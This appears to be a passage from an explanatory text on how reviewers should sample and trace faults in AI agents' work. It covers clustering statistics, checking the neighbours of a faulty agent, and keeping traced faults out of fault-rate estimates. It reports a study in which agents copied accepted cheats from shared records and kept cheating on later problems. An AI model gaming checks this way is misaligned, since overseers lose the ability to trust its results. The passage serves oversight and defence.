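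Real teams are seldom all good or all bad. Survey statisticians use a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if results from the same team are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are all the same. With *m* checks per team, *n* checks give about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. If 2 of the 100 teams had an accepted cheat in their records, and their agents cheated 94% of the time and all others 4%, *ρ* would be about 0.29. The 150 checks would then be worth about 40.

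As the first row shows, a random sample of all the results describes them just as reliably when there is clustering, but clustering makes the sample a poor predictor of later results. If a cheat enters a shared record on Tuesday, a clean sample from Monday doesn't show what the agents will do on Wednesday. In Vaid's networks, cheating nearly tripled in three rounds.

Mistakes can also cluster when a single system does all the work. Suppose 4 of Nolla's first 100 patients have rosacea, a skin condition that can look like acne, and the AI gets only those four wrong. It agrees with the physicians on 96% of patients, which meets the target, but it may go on to get every later patient with rosacea wrong. The pattern can't be seen from the percentage, but a physician who reads the four disagreements together would probably notice that they all involve rosacea.

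### Tracing a fault to its neighbours

Checking one or two results from every team is a good way to find teams where most of the work is faulty. It is much less reliable when only a tenth of a team's results are faulty, because a single check would miss the problem nine times out of ten. The reviewer can't check every team thoroughly, but can start with a few results from each and check more from any team where a fault turns up.

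In Vaid's networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, so a reviewer who found one cheater and checked its six neighbours could expect to find two or three more. Checking six agents without a cheating neighbour would find 0.1 cheaters on average. Checking six agents at random would find about 1.8 once 30% of the network was cheating, so checking neighbours has the greatest advantage over random checks while cheating is still rare.

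The reviewer also has to trace the cheating back to the agent that cheated first, or other agents can still copy its code. This requires a log of which agents read which files, and the logging has to start before anything goes wrong.

A cheating agent's later work is also worth checking. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even when that problem came with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Ending the session therefore seems to remove most of the effect, but the reviewer still has to check the work done before then.

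Tracing misses faults that agents share without having been in contact. For example, two teams may make the same mistake because they both use an outdated instruction file, or a model that is wrong about a software library. After finding such a fault, the reviewer should check other work that the same cause could have affected.

Faults that the reviewer finds by tracing don't belong in the estimate of the overall fault rate. If 100 random checks find one fault, and 20 checks on its neighbours find nine more, the estimate is still 1%, not 10 out of 120. A team that combined the two would wrongly conclude that its agents had become eight times worse, because its reviewers chose the extra 20 checks where they expected to find faults.
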